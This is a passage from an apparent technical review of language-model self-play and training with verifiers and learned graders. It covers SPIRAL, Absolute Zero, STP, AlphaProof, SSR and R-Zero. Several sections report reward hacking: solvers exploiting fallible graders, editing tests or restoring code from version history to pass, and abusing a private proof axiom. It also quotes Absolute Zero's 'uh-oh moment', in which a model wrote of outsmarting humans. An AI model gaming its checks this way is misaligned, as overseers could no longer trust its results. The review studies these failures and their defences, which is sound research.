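Better selection rules can delay or prevent the decline. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), performance with ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while performance with a pessimistic rule, which lowers scores that the evaluator has little basis for, kept improving. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) surveys other remedies, such as combining several reward models, and studies soft best-of-n, which compromises between sampling normally and always taking the top score. These rules use the evaluator more carefully, but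 they don't give it new evidence about which answers are good.

### How harder tasks spoil a fallible grader's labels

A learned grader can become less useful even if nobody exploits it. Suppose it accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. If the solver is right in a fraction p of its attempts, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

0.95p / (0.95p + 0.05(1 − p)).

| Solver's true success rate | Correct answers accepted, per 10,000 attempts | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are correct |
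|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 20% | 1,900 | 400 | 83% |
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 2% | 190 | 490 | 28% |

The grader's error rates are the same in every row, but the labels get worse because harder tasks produce more wrong answers for it to accept. A proposer that is rewarded more for difficult tasks therefore moves the loop toward the rows with worse labels. To keep 83% of accepted answers correct at a 2% success rate, the grader would have to accept only 0.4% of wrong answers instead of 5%. An exact checker accepts no wrong answers, however hard the task.

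The grader also distorts the pass rate, which many loops use to choose tasks. When 2% of attempts are correct, it accepts 6.8% of them all, and when a question has no correct answer, it still accepts 5%. An impossible question can therefore look hard but solvable. More sampling makes this worse. If the grader's errors are independent, it has a 96% chance of accepting at least one of 64 wrong answers.

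The harm from wrong labels depends on how training uses them. A model trained to imitate the accepted answers also learns the wrong ones among them. Policy-gradient training tolerates random errors better. With 5% of labels wrong at random, correct answers receive an average reward of 0.95 and wrong ones 0.05, so the average update still favours correct answers.

The individual updates become noisier, though. When all eight answers in a GRPO group are wrong, an exact checker leaves the model unchanged, but the fallible grader, which accepts 5% of wrong answers, has a 34% chance of accepting at least one. A single accepted answer among eight gets an advantage of +2.65. The resulting updates towards wrong answers partly cancel out if the errors are random, but they add up when a learned grader repeats the same mistake, as it tends to do. The false-acceptance rate will rise above 5% as the solver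 learns to write the kind of wrong answer that the grader accepts.

### Searching over reasoning steps

Unlike best-of-n, which scores only finished answers, tree search also scores unfinished ones, so it can abandon a bad line of reasoning early. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, compare this search to a game in which a position is the question plus the reasoning so far, and a move is the next step of reasoning. Adding the step to the text gives the new position exactly, so the search doesn't need a learned model like MuZero's. But it can't list all the possible moves, and during the search it can't check whether a finished solution is correct.

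Two kinds of learned evaluator are common. An outcome value model estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. A step-level reward model, also called a process reward model (PRM), scores whether individual steps are sound. These measures differ because a sound step may not help reach a correct answer.

Two search methods are common:

- Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial solutions. With a beam of eight and eight continuations of each, the evaluator scores 64 candidates at every step and the search keeps the best eight.
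- Monte Carlo tree search works much as it does in AlphaZero, but samples its possible moves from the language model. In Cinquin and colleagues' version, the model writes each new branch through to a final answer, and the search averages the evaluator's scores for those answers back up the tree.

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling. A learned model guided the beam search, but the final check was exact, and a problem counted as solved if any finished solution was correct. On level-4 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, beam search with an outcome value model led by 17.7 percentage points when each method produced one solution, but trailed by 19.3 points when each produced 32. On the hardest level, with no problems of that level in training, it led by 1.2 points with one solution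 and trailed by 32.8 with 32.

The evaluator caused most of the failures. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, there was a step where it discarded all the partial solutions that could still have led to the right answer because it ranked them too low. Repeated sampling discards nothing along the way, so it overtakes guided search once there are enough samples. Yu and colleagues used older models with 7 billion parameters, and better evaluators would probably move the crossover point. Still, the evaluator did worst on hard and unfamiliar problems, which a self-made curriculum moves towards.

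Cinquin and colleagues also used the step-level model to choose the final answer. Across 23 sets of maths problems, best-of-8 got 72.7% right, beam search up to 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%. The differences were not statistically significant, but the tree searches generated far more text. At least one of eight ordinary samples was correct 79.8% of the time, so the evaluator sometimes chose a wrong answer when a right one was available. Its scores correlated with correctness at about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. The study covers only one model and its matching evaluator.

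A learned evaluator can miss a bad reasoning step when the writing is fluent. *Whether or Where?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which step-level reward models kept giving high scores to fluent reasoning after researchers had altered its meaning.

### DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts

DeepSeek tried both step-level rewards and tree search while developing R1, its first widely known reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for abandoning step-level reward models. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to decide whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, a learned step-level reward leads to reward hacking, and retraining the reward model takes more computing power and complicates training. The paper says such models are good at ranking finished answers and guiding search,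 but that their benefit did not justify the extra computation in large-scale training.

The tree-search experiment was closer to AlphaZero. DeepSeek had the model divide its answers into marked steps, searched over them with a pre-trained value model, used the resulting questions and answers to train both models, and then repeated the process. Text offers far more possible continuations than a board game does, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could expand each point in the tree, and the search sometimes got stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model guided every step, and DeepSeek found it hard to train one accurate enough for the model to keep improving. DeepSeek concluded that search can help a finished model answer questions, but that repeated improvement through self-search "remains a significant challenge".

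The paper describes these failures without giving figures and cautions that they do not show that the methods cannot work. DeepSeek instead trained R1-Zero purely with RLVR, sampling 16 answers to each question. The model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. As with the Go program QZero, training worked without tree search when the final results were reliable. R1-Zero also learned to check its work and try alternatives within one long answer, so some of the search took place in the text itself.

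DeepSeek did use a learned model to give the final score for general helpfulness, where it had no answer key. In one run, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. The company therefore added preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning. It had more success with a language model that compared an answer with a known solution, at least for short, well-defined answers. That judge is also a model, but training can't change the reference answer.

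### Later work with search

Search can still improve the results of a strong reasoning model. R1 solved 79.8% of the 2024 AIME problems on an average attempt, but it solved 90.0% of them at least once in 64 attempts, so a good selector could raise its accuracy.

Some later systems use search mainly to use computing time more efficiently. *PRISM-MCTS* (2026) stores useful approaches and past errors, and explores fewer lines of reasoning than an earlier tree-search method at a similar depth. *PROPA* (2025), which works on questions about images, trains a step-level model on successful search trees. At test time, the model's score replaces the slow process of completing every branch. These efficiency gains don't establish the cycle DeepSeek was looking for, in which better search trains a better evaluator for the next round.

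Other projects use search in training. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, describes ReST-MCTS*, which uses learned step values to find good reasoning paths for later training. *DeepSearch* (2025) combines tree search with RLVR, and DeepMind's AlphaProof pairs search with a proof checker. If the final result is checked exactly, a bad learned guide can make the search miss a solution but cannot make it accept a false one. However, a check of only the final answer can still pass a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning, which a proof checker would reject.

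In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a model proposes ways to improve language-model training. Testing every proposal would require too many expensive experiments, so a second model predicts the gain, and this prediction serves as the reward. The predictor is periodically recalibrated using selected real experiments.

MuZero gets a real result from every board game, but this system never tests most of its proposals. Training can therefore favour proposals whose benefits the predictor overstates, until a real experiment exposes the error. Random checks would measure the predictor's average accuracy, but the proposals with the highest predicted gains most need testing, because selecting for high predictions also selects for overestimates.

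## Language-model self-play scored by games, programs and proofs

A self-play loop does not need a learned grader when something other than a model determines the result. In the setup closest to AlphaZero, a language model plays a game against itself in text while a rules engine keeps score. In other systems, the model writes its own programming puzzles, theorems or software bugs, and a Python interpreter, proof checker or test suite grades the answers.

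### Text games under a rules engine

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained models on three two-player games: noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, which has three cards and one round of betting. The same model plays both sides, and the prompt specifies which. On each turn the model writes its reasoning and then a move, and the game engine processes only the move. The engine gives the winner +1 and the loser −1, or both players 0 for a draw. A policy-gradient update then makes everything the winner wrote more likely, including the reasoning.

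The game engine checks only who won. A player that wins after muddled reasoning gets the same reward as one that wins after sound reasoning, so training favours sound reasoning only to the extent that it wins more games.

The two sides of a game are often unequal, which makes training unstable. Suppose the first player at noughts and crosses averages +0.4 and the second −0.4. Against a shared baseline of zero, a draw earns the second player no credit, although it is better than that side's average. SPIRAL therefore keeps a separate running average for each game and side, which gives the draw an advantage of +0.4. Without this correction, the models stopped reasoning early in the training run, even though the game results were exact. Their written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and general reasoning scores fell from 44% to 40%.

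After 400 training steps, Liu and colleagues tested the models on eight benchmarks, six of them in mathematics. For comparison, they trained each model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

| Starting model | Average before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
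| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

A ten-point gain is striking because the training data contains no mathematics, but the large gains all came from base models, which have had little training in following instructions. A base model can lose marks by rambling or answering in the wrong format, and practice at any task with a strict format may partly correct this. The two models that already had instruction or reasoning training gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. The game scores also suggest that the base model had basic weaknesses before self-play. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, it won 17.5% of its noughts and crosses games, while a player choosing moves at random won 24.5%. Self-play raised its average win rate across six games from 18.7% to 59.5%, but an instruction-tuned model used for comparison won 57.6%.

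Liu and colleagues argue that the games teach habits of reasoning. They had GPT-4.1 label 290 game records and 46,792 maths solutions. In the samples from late in training, it found case-by-case analysis in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. Expected-value calculations, common in the poker games, appeared in 78% of the games and 28% of the solutions. These counts are consistent with transfer, but they don't show that the habits caused the higher scores. Training on Kuhn poker alone was nearly enough to produce those scores, taking the 4B model to 43.4.

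The choice of opponent did affect training. Models that trained against a fixed Gemini opponent went from winning none of their games to 62.5%, and their reasoning scores levelled off once they had found its weaknesses. In self-play, the win rate against a copy from 16 steps earlier stayed between 50% and 53%. A model that cycled through strategies without improving would also be evenly matched with its earlier copies, so the evidence of progress has to come from the outside tests.

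### The Absolute Zero loop

A handful of games exercises a handful of skills. Zhao and colleagues wanted a much wider supply of tasks with equally firm answers, and Absolute Zero gets them from small Python programs. Each task starts from a triplet (p, i, o), in which p is a program, i an input and o = p(i) the output. Hiding one part of the triplet makes a puzzle:

- **Deduction:** the solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output. Python compares the predicted value with the real one.
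- **Abduction:** the solver sees the program and the output, and looks for an input that produces it. Python runs the program on the suggested input, so any input that works counts as correct.
- **Induction:** the solver sees some input-output pairs and a short message describing the program, and writes a program that fits them. Python runs that program on further pairs that the solver has not seen.

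For deduction and abduction tasks, the proposer writes a program and an input, and running the program produces the output. The model therefore cannot write a wrong answer key.

In an invented example, the proposer writes a function that removes repeated numbers from a list, sorts the rest and returns the second largest, which in Python is `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`. The proposer also supplies the input [4, 9, 2, 9]. The proposal then goes through three checks.

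1. Python runs the program to see whether it returns something without an error. Here it returns 4. With the input [3, 3] it would have crashed, because only one number is left after removing the repeat, and the system would have rejected the proposal.
2. The system searches the program for forbidden packages, such as those that could interfere with the computer's files. This program uses none.
3. Python runs the program again and gets 4 again, so the system treats it as deterministic.

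The triplet now enters a buffer, a growing store of valid tasks. In the deduction version, a solver that overlooks the repeated 9 will answer 9 and fail. In the abduction version, a solver might answer [4, 5]. Python accepts this answer because it also gives 4, even though it differs from the original input.

For an induction task, the model takes a stored program and writes new inputs for it, along with a message for the solver. Suppose the program returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. The solver sees that [1, 2, 3] gives 2 and [6, 4] gives 4, while the pairs for [8, 3, 8, 6] and [7, 0, 7, 7] stay hidden. A solution that doesn't remove repeats fits both visible pairs, but returns 8 and 7 on the hidden inputs instead of 6 and 0. Python can verify the pairs but can't check the message, so the message may be wrong. For example, "return the second number in the list" also fits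 both visible pairs, but a solver that followed it would return 3 instead of 6 for [8, 3, 8, 6].

The buffer begins with a single trivial triplet, a function that returns its input unchanged. Before training starts, the model uses it to write an initial set of tasks. During training, the proposer's prompt includes several old tasks from the buffer, and the proposer must write something different. When a round yields too few valid tasks, old ones make up the shortfall. Every valid triplet enters the buffer, even if it earns the proposer no reward.

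The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong but correctly formatted one and −1 for a badly formatted one. The proposer gets a higher reward for tasks the solver often fails, provided the solver sometimes succeeds. Rewards aren't directly comparable between the two roles or among the three task types, so the training program compares each reward only with others from the same role and task type. It therefore uses six baselines in one joint update of the shared weights.

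### How far two runs establish determinism

A program is deterministic if it gives the same output every time it runs on the same input. No finite number of runs can prove this, and Absolute Zero makes two, to save computing time. If a program returns one value with probability q and another value otherwise, two runs agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

That is 50% for a coin flip and 98% when q = 0.99. Unless the list of forbidden packages happens to exclude it, a program whose output depends on the date will produce the same output when rerun on the same day, but its output won't match the stored answer the next day.

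The coin flip is a bigger problem if it passes the check, because even a perfect solver matches the stored output only half the time. The task then looks moderately difficult, and the proposer earns a reward for it. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often this happens. It is probably rare at first, since most short programs are deterministic, but the proposer can learn during training to write more programs that wrongly pass the check.

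### What Absolute Zero achieved

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on human-written programming and mathematics benchmarks. The overall score is the average of the programming and mathematics scores.

| Starting model | Programming | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 |
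| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |

The 7B Coder model beat the best comparable model trained on human-written problems, which scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 problems. Among the Coder models, the gain grew with size, from 5.7 points at 3B to 13.2 at 14B. Llama gained much less, and training the same Llama model on human-written maths problems instead raised its score slightly more, to 20.5.

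Most of the improvement came in mathematics, which the loop doesn't train on. As with SPIRAL, part of it may be ability that the starting model already had but seldom showed. Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B scores 46.7 overall, almost the same as the plain 7B model after Absolute Zero training, though the Coder version ended well above that. Some of the tests are also small. Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 6.7% to 20.0%, which is an increase from two correct answers to six out of 30.

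The plain 7B version scored 46.8 overall with the full system. In separate tests, the score fell to 43.3 with deduction tasks alone, to 43.8 without old tasks as examples for the proposer, and to 45.4 with an untrained proposer. Variety in the tasks seems to have contributed more than teaching the proposer to aim at the right difficulty.

Zhao and colleagues also report disturbing reasoning from the Llama version, which they call the "uh-oh moment". In one example, the model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". A few strange passages from one small model are weak evidence of a lasting goal, but they do show a gap in the supervision, since Python checks only the final answer. Zhao and colleagues conclude that such systems still need human oversight.

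### What a proof checker certifies

Running a program settles one input at a time, while a proof can cover infinitely many cases. Lean, the proof assistant in Schaul's example, represents a mathematical statement as a type and a proof as a term of that type. People and models usually build the term with tactics, which are commands that simplify a goal or split it into parts. A small core program called the kernel then checks the complete term. If the kernel accepts it, the statement follows from Lean's axioms, no matter how the proof was produced.

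Lean's kernel can't check that a formal statement matches what its author meant. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. If someone translates "subtracting 5 from n and adding it back gives n" with n as a natural number, the formal statement is false, because n = 3 gives 5. A similarly careless translation can make a hard problem trivial, and Lean will accept the trivial proof. Acceptance also doesn't show that a theorem is interesting, since Lean accepts a proof that 2 + 2 = 4.

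### STP's conjectures at the edge of provability

The standard way to train a prover is expert iteration, in which the model attempts a fixed collection of statements and trains on the proofs that the checker accepts. Training stalls when the remaining statements are too hard. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) measured this on LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 statements that they had translated for the proof assistant Isabelle. Once their model had proved about 11.4% of the collection, only 131 of 2.5 million further proof attempts succeeded.

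STP adds a conjecturer, which writes new statements for the prover to practise on. The conjecturer receives a known theorem, its proof and a lemma from that proof, and writes a related statement. The prover makes several attempts at each conjecture and each unproved statement in the collection. The conjecturer then trains on the conjectures that the prover found hard but could prove, meaning those it proved in at least one but no more than a quarter of its attempts.

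Every accepted proof is valid, so any conjecture with a pass rate above zero must be true. A learned grader's pass rate can't guarantee this. A conjecture with a pass rate of zero may be false or just too hard to prove. STP does not distinguish between these cases and excludes both from training.

True and difficult conjectures can still be poor exercises. A statement can be made hard just by adding complications, so STP discards the fifth of the remaining conjectures whose proofs are shortest relative to the statement. It also requires the proof to use the supplied lemma, which keeps the conjecture connected to its source. Rewarding each conjecture separately could lead the conjecturer to write many variations on one theme, so STP gives more weight to conjectures that resemble the unproved statements in LeanWorkbook. Lean does not certify any of these qualities, and STP instead uses rules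 of thumb and LeanWorkbook, a human-made collection, as a guide to what is worth proving.

At least 47% of STP's conjectures received a proof, so the prover had far more to learn from. In the Lean experiment, the model wrote 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs. During training, it proved 28.5% of the training statements in LeanWorkbook at least once, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier result from expert iteration. On miniF2F, a separate test set of competition problems, the final model proved 65.0% with up to 3,200 attempts each. It proved only 8 of 644 problems from the Putnam, a university competition.

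Self-play in theorem proving also differs from chess because the conjecturer and prover have different roles and cooperate. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) points out that most existing theory covers opponents, so results about convergence to a Nash equilibrium don't carry over. The paper instead studies when a conjecturer and prover can expand the set of theorems they can prove.

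### AlphaProof and imperfect translations

AlphaProof keeps more of AlphaZero's design. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe a 3-billion-parameter network that suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A tree search uses both outputs, much as AlphaZero's search uses move probabilities and values, and Lean executes each tactic. A reward of −1 for every tactic encourages short proofs.

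Unlike Go, mathematics has no standard opening position, so the system needs many different problems to start from. DeepMind used a version of its Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. On a sample of 50 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, the model's first translation was correct for only 60% of the problems, and for 33.3% of those in combinatorics.

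Errors at that rate did much less damage here than they would in an answer key, because AlphaProof may try to prove or disprove each statement, and Lean checks either result. A mistranslated problem is still a precise statement, and AlphaProof can learn from a correct proof that it is false. The errors change which problems AlphaProof practises on, but the reward for each one stays exact. If the translations had drifted towards trivial statements, the training would have become less useful, and Lean's checks would not have detected this.

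For the hardest problems, AlphaProof works more like a proposer-solver loop. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of a single problem, including simpler cases, generalisations and possible lemmas, and the prover trains on them before it solves the original. Hubert and colleagues measured the benefit on past non-geometry IMO problems and on Putnam problems.

| Computing per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
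|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days of training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days of training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, each after two to three days of training on variants. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and the combined score of 28 out of 42 was one point short of a gold medal. Experts translated the competition problems by hand. A wrong translation does little harm among 80 million practice problems, but here it would have meant proving the wrong theorem.

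### Self-play in software repair

Programming work offers another kind of automatic check, the test suite. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, had one model with 32 billion parameters both break and repair real software. Their system, SSR, gives the model a code repository in a sandbox, with no instructions for running its tests. In the proposer's role, the model explores the code and produces five things:

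- a change that introduces a bug;
- a change that removes or weakens tests, so that the bug goes unnoticed;
- a script that runs the tests;
- a parser that turns the test output into a list of passes and failures;
- a list of the test files to restore before grading.

The system then checks that the tests pass on the original code, that enough of them fail once the bug is in place, and that the weakened tests hide some of those failures. It also checks that every file the proposer altered contributes to the bug, by repairing one file at a time and seeing whether at least one failing test then passes. The solver receives the broken code and the tests that the proposer removed. Its reward is +1 if all the tests pass after its repair and −1 otherwise. Some failed repairs become new bugs for it to fix.

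SSR raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, the model scored higher than a comparison model that learned from human-written problem descriptions and tests. Both benchmarks describe each problem in ordinary English, although SSR training included no such descriptions.

People still supplied much of what SSR relies on. The test files must already exist in the repository, so the programmers who wrote them set the standard of correct behaviour. Wei and colleagues see this human-made material as an advantage over Absolute Zero. They argue that someone who could only interact with a Python interpreter would learn Python thoroughly but miss the knowledge contained in real software. The model does write the parser, however, which is a small part of its own grader.

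A bug can pass the checks without being useful for training. When Wei and colleagues simply asked for a bug, the model tended to make one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and the solver learned little from them. Asking it to delete substantial pieces of code worked better, and mixing in reversals of old changes from the project's history worked best. The later *SWE-growth* (2026) starts from the same problem, that a valid repair task may offer the current model nothing useful to learn. Li and colleagues find the problem across training environments generally, where methods for checking correctness are well developed but researchers have done much less on measuring diversity, complexity and resemblance to real work.

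### Starting from random weights

All these systems begin with a model already trained on a very large amount of human text. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from random weights, as AlphaZero did. One small network, the generator, writes programs for a very simple computer, and a second, the learner, predicts the programs' output one byte at a time. The correct next byte is the one the program produced. The programming language has only a few instructions but can in principle express any computation. Every string of instructions runs and stops within a set limit, so the loop doesn't need to check for broken programs.

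That makes the answers fully grounded, but a bad reward could still have ruined the loop. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding the generator for output that was hard to predict. But the programs can read random bytes, and a program that copied them into its output would score highly while teaching the learner nothing.

The final reward measures learning progress. It compares how a program's output would change the learner's weights with how those weights have changed over the second half of training so far. Familiar output barely changes the weights, and noise pushes them in unrelated directions, so both earn little. Output that extends what the learner has recently been learning earns the most.

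The generator found programs for the Fibonacci sequence within 512 rounds, while sampling programs at random would be expected to take more than 53,000. As training went on, the learner also got better at predicting real text, images, music and speech, although neither network had trained on any. The improvement followed a power law in compute, and learning from randomly sampled programs was much slower. Data from a hand-designed grammar worked better for text and code, but worse for images and sound. The learner could also pick up simple tasks, such as reversing a string, from examples and do them with almost 100% accuracy.

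These networks had fewer than 25 million parameters. Cowsik and colleagues used real text and DNA sequences to choose training settings, but not as training data. The method can teach general patterns such as copying, repetition and nesting, but running more invented programs won't teach a network facts such as the capital of France.

### Incomplete tests, faulty checkers and shortcuts

A test suite checks a program on only some of its possible inputs. If a faulty program is wrong on 10% of inputs, it has a 59% chance of passing five independent tests. Absolute Zero's hidden pairs have this weakness, and so do SSR's test suites, where a repair can pass every test and still break something untested. More tests reduce the risk, but a solver under training will keep finding faulty programs that pass. A valid proof covers every case of its statement, so the equivalent risk in mathematics is that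 the statement does not express what was intended.

The checker can also have flaws. To search efficiently, AlphaProof's version of Lean contains a private axiom that temporarily closes unfinished goals. A prover that managed to invoke this axiom could "prove" anything. DeepMind therefore rechecks every finished proof in standard Lean and confirms that it depends only on Lean's three usual axioms. People still have to trust Lean's kernel, but it is much smaller than the software around it and does not change during training.

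In software repair, the solver works inside the environment that grades it, which gives it more ways to cheat. It could edit the tests until they pass, so SSR restores the original test files before grading. It could also look for the answer in the project's full version history, which is normally kept in a hidden folder. A 2025 report on SWE-bench's public issue tracker described loopholes of this kind in the repositories that agents received.

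In SSR, the working code existed just before the proposer broke it, so a solver could have restored it from the version history with a single command, passed every test and earned the full reward without diagnosing anything. More tests would not have helped, because the restored code was correct. Wei and colleagues therefore delete the history and create a fresh repository before the solver starts.

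## Language-model self-play scored by the model's own votes and judgements

Python, Lean and test suites can check only some of what people want from a language model. R-Zero doesn't use them even for mathematics, and instead treats the solver's most common answer as correct. Tasks like writing an email or giving advice have no single answer to vote on, so other systems have a model grade the response.

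### The R-Zero loop

R-Zero starts with two copies of one base model, a proposer and a solver, and trains them separately. Huang and colleagues repeat this cycle:

1. The solver's weights stay fixed while the proposer trains. The proposer writes maths questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The proposer earns most when half the answers agree with the most common one, and loses reward for questions that resemble others in the same batch.
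2. The proposer's weights now stay fixed, and it writes 8,000 questions.
3. The solver answers each question ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label.
4. The system keeps a question only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the label.
5. The solver trains on the remaining questions for 15 steps of GRPO, earning 1 for an answer that matches the label and 0 otherwise.

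The proposer is prompted to write a problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve and to give the final answer, but the label comes only from the solver's vote.

Suppose the proposer writes the question "How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 contain the digit 7?" The correct answer is 19. A common mistake is to add the ten numbers that end in 7 to the ten from 70 to 79, which counts 77 twice and gives 20.

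In a good case, six of the ten answers are 19, three are 20 and one is 10. The label is 19, and the question passes the filter with 60% agreement. If five of eight new answers sampled in training are 19, each of those five gets an advantage of +0.77 and each of the other three gets −1.29. This makes the solver more likely to answer 19, which is correct.

Now suppose six answers are 20, three are 19 and one is 10. The label is 20, agreement is again 60%, and the question passes as before. If five of eight new answers are 20, each of those gets +0.77, and any correct answer gets −1.29. The proposer earns the same reward as in the good case, and nothing else the loop measures differs between the two cases.

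The mistake may then become hard to undo, because once eight or more of ten answers are 20, the filter discards the question as too easy and the solver stops practising on it. The filter's lower limit removes many bad questions, since ambiguous questions tend to produce scattered answers. But its upper limit discards the questions with the most agreement, whose labels are usually the most reliable.

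### R-Zero's results

Huang and colleagues tested four base models after three cycles, using GPT-4o to check whether each model's final answers matched the known answers. The scores below are averages over seven maths benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | R-Zero, untrained proposer | R-Zero | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.57 | 45.01 | 49.93 | 46.42 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.64 | 52.10 | 53.72 | 52.68 |
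| OctoThinker-3B | 26.64 | 27.51 | 29.32 | 27.23 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.41 | 36.98 | 38.52 | 36.60 |

These averages come from the paper's main results table and agree with the individual benchmark scores there. The abstract and parts of the text give slightly different figures, apparently from an earlier version. For example, the maths gain for Qwen3-4B-Base is 6.49 points in the abstract and 7.36 in the table.

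R-Zero, whose labels are ungrounded, beat Absolute Zero, whose answers come from Python, on all four models. This may be partly because R-Zero trains on maths questions, while Absolute Zero trains on programs and has to transfer what it learns to mathematics. R-Zero's lead also disappears on some of the hardest problems. With Qwen3-8B-Base, Absolute Zero scored 18.4% and 18.2% on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, against 15.4% and 13.3% for R-Zero. On three general reasoning benchmarks, R-Zero's average was higher for three of the models, though by only 0.1 points on Qwen3-8B-Base. On the fourth model, OctoThinker-3B, Absolute Zero averaged 16.03 and R-Zero 11.12.

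Training the proposer helped every model. It accounted for about two-thirds of the gain on Qwen3-4B-Base but only a third on Qwen3-8B-Base, where questions from an untrained proposer already raised the score by 3.46 points.

In separate tests on the 4B model, removing the penalty for similar questions lowered the maths average from 49.07 to 45.76. Removing the agreement filter lowered it to 47.35 and lowered general reasoning more sharply, from 31.15 to 26.69. A model trained with R-Zero and then on human-labelled maths problems scored 2.35 points higher than one trained only on the labelled problems.

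Chu and colleagues reran R-Zero to compare it with J-Zero and confirmed the gains in mathematics, from 44.31 to 48.36 on the 4B model and from 45.44 to 51.20 on the 8B. *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported a less favourable rerun, although Chengsong Huang led both papers. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already had instruction training, all seven scores fell, including both AIME scores.

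Side effects also differed between the reruns. On IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a response follows explicit instructions, Qwen3-8B-Base fell from 43.07% to 37.56% in the G-Zero experiments but rose from 46.40% to 50.46% in Chu and colleagues' experiments. The G-Zero team trained only a small set of added weights, which may explain the difference.

### How the improvement ends

R-Zero's labels become less accurate as its questions get harder. Huang and colleagues checked the labels of 200 questions from each of the first three iterations against GPT-4o's answers, which they treated as correct. By that standard, 79% of the labels were right in the first iteration, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The solver from the first iteration scored 59% on the first iteration's questions and 47% on the third's, so the questions had become harder.

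A second check used Gemini's answers as the standard and ran for one more iteration. It also included a version of R-Zero in which a single model plays both roles. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base:

| Iteration | Two models: maths score | Two models: correct labels | One model: maths score | One model: correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.06 | 71.0% | 47.31 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.44 | 56.2% | 46.95 | 46.6% |
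| 3 | 49.12 | 48.8% | 45.57 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.52 | 42.2% | 43.89 | 33.8% |

The two checks differ by 14 points in the third iteration, and both GPT-4o and Gemini can be wrong about hard questions. The exact level is therefore uncertain, but both checks show a steep fall.

With two models, the score rose through the third iteration, by which time Gemini disagreed with more than half of the labels, so some of the improvement may not depend on correct labels. In the fourth iteration the score fell to 46.52, about the same as Absolute Zero's, so R-Zero's advantage on this model depended on stopping before then.

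The single-model version peaked in the first iteration. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but Python supplies the answers, so the model's overconfidence can't make them wrong.

Larger models kept improving for longer. The 0.6B model peaked in the first iteration, while the 4B model improved for three. The 0.6B model began to get worse when 70.6% of its labels were correct, whereas the 4B model was still improving at 48.8%. Huang and colleagues therefore argue that wrong labels are not the main cause of the decline. They suggest that training only on self-generated data may cause a model to lose diversity or amplify its own biases.

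At each stage, the measured label accuracy was about the same for the 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B models, so it can't explain why the larger models keep improving for longer. Wrong labels could still end the improvement in each model if smaller models tolerate fewer of them. Training on the same questions with corrected labels would test this.

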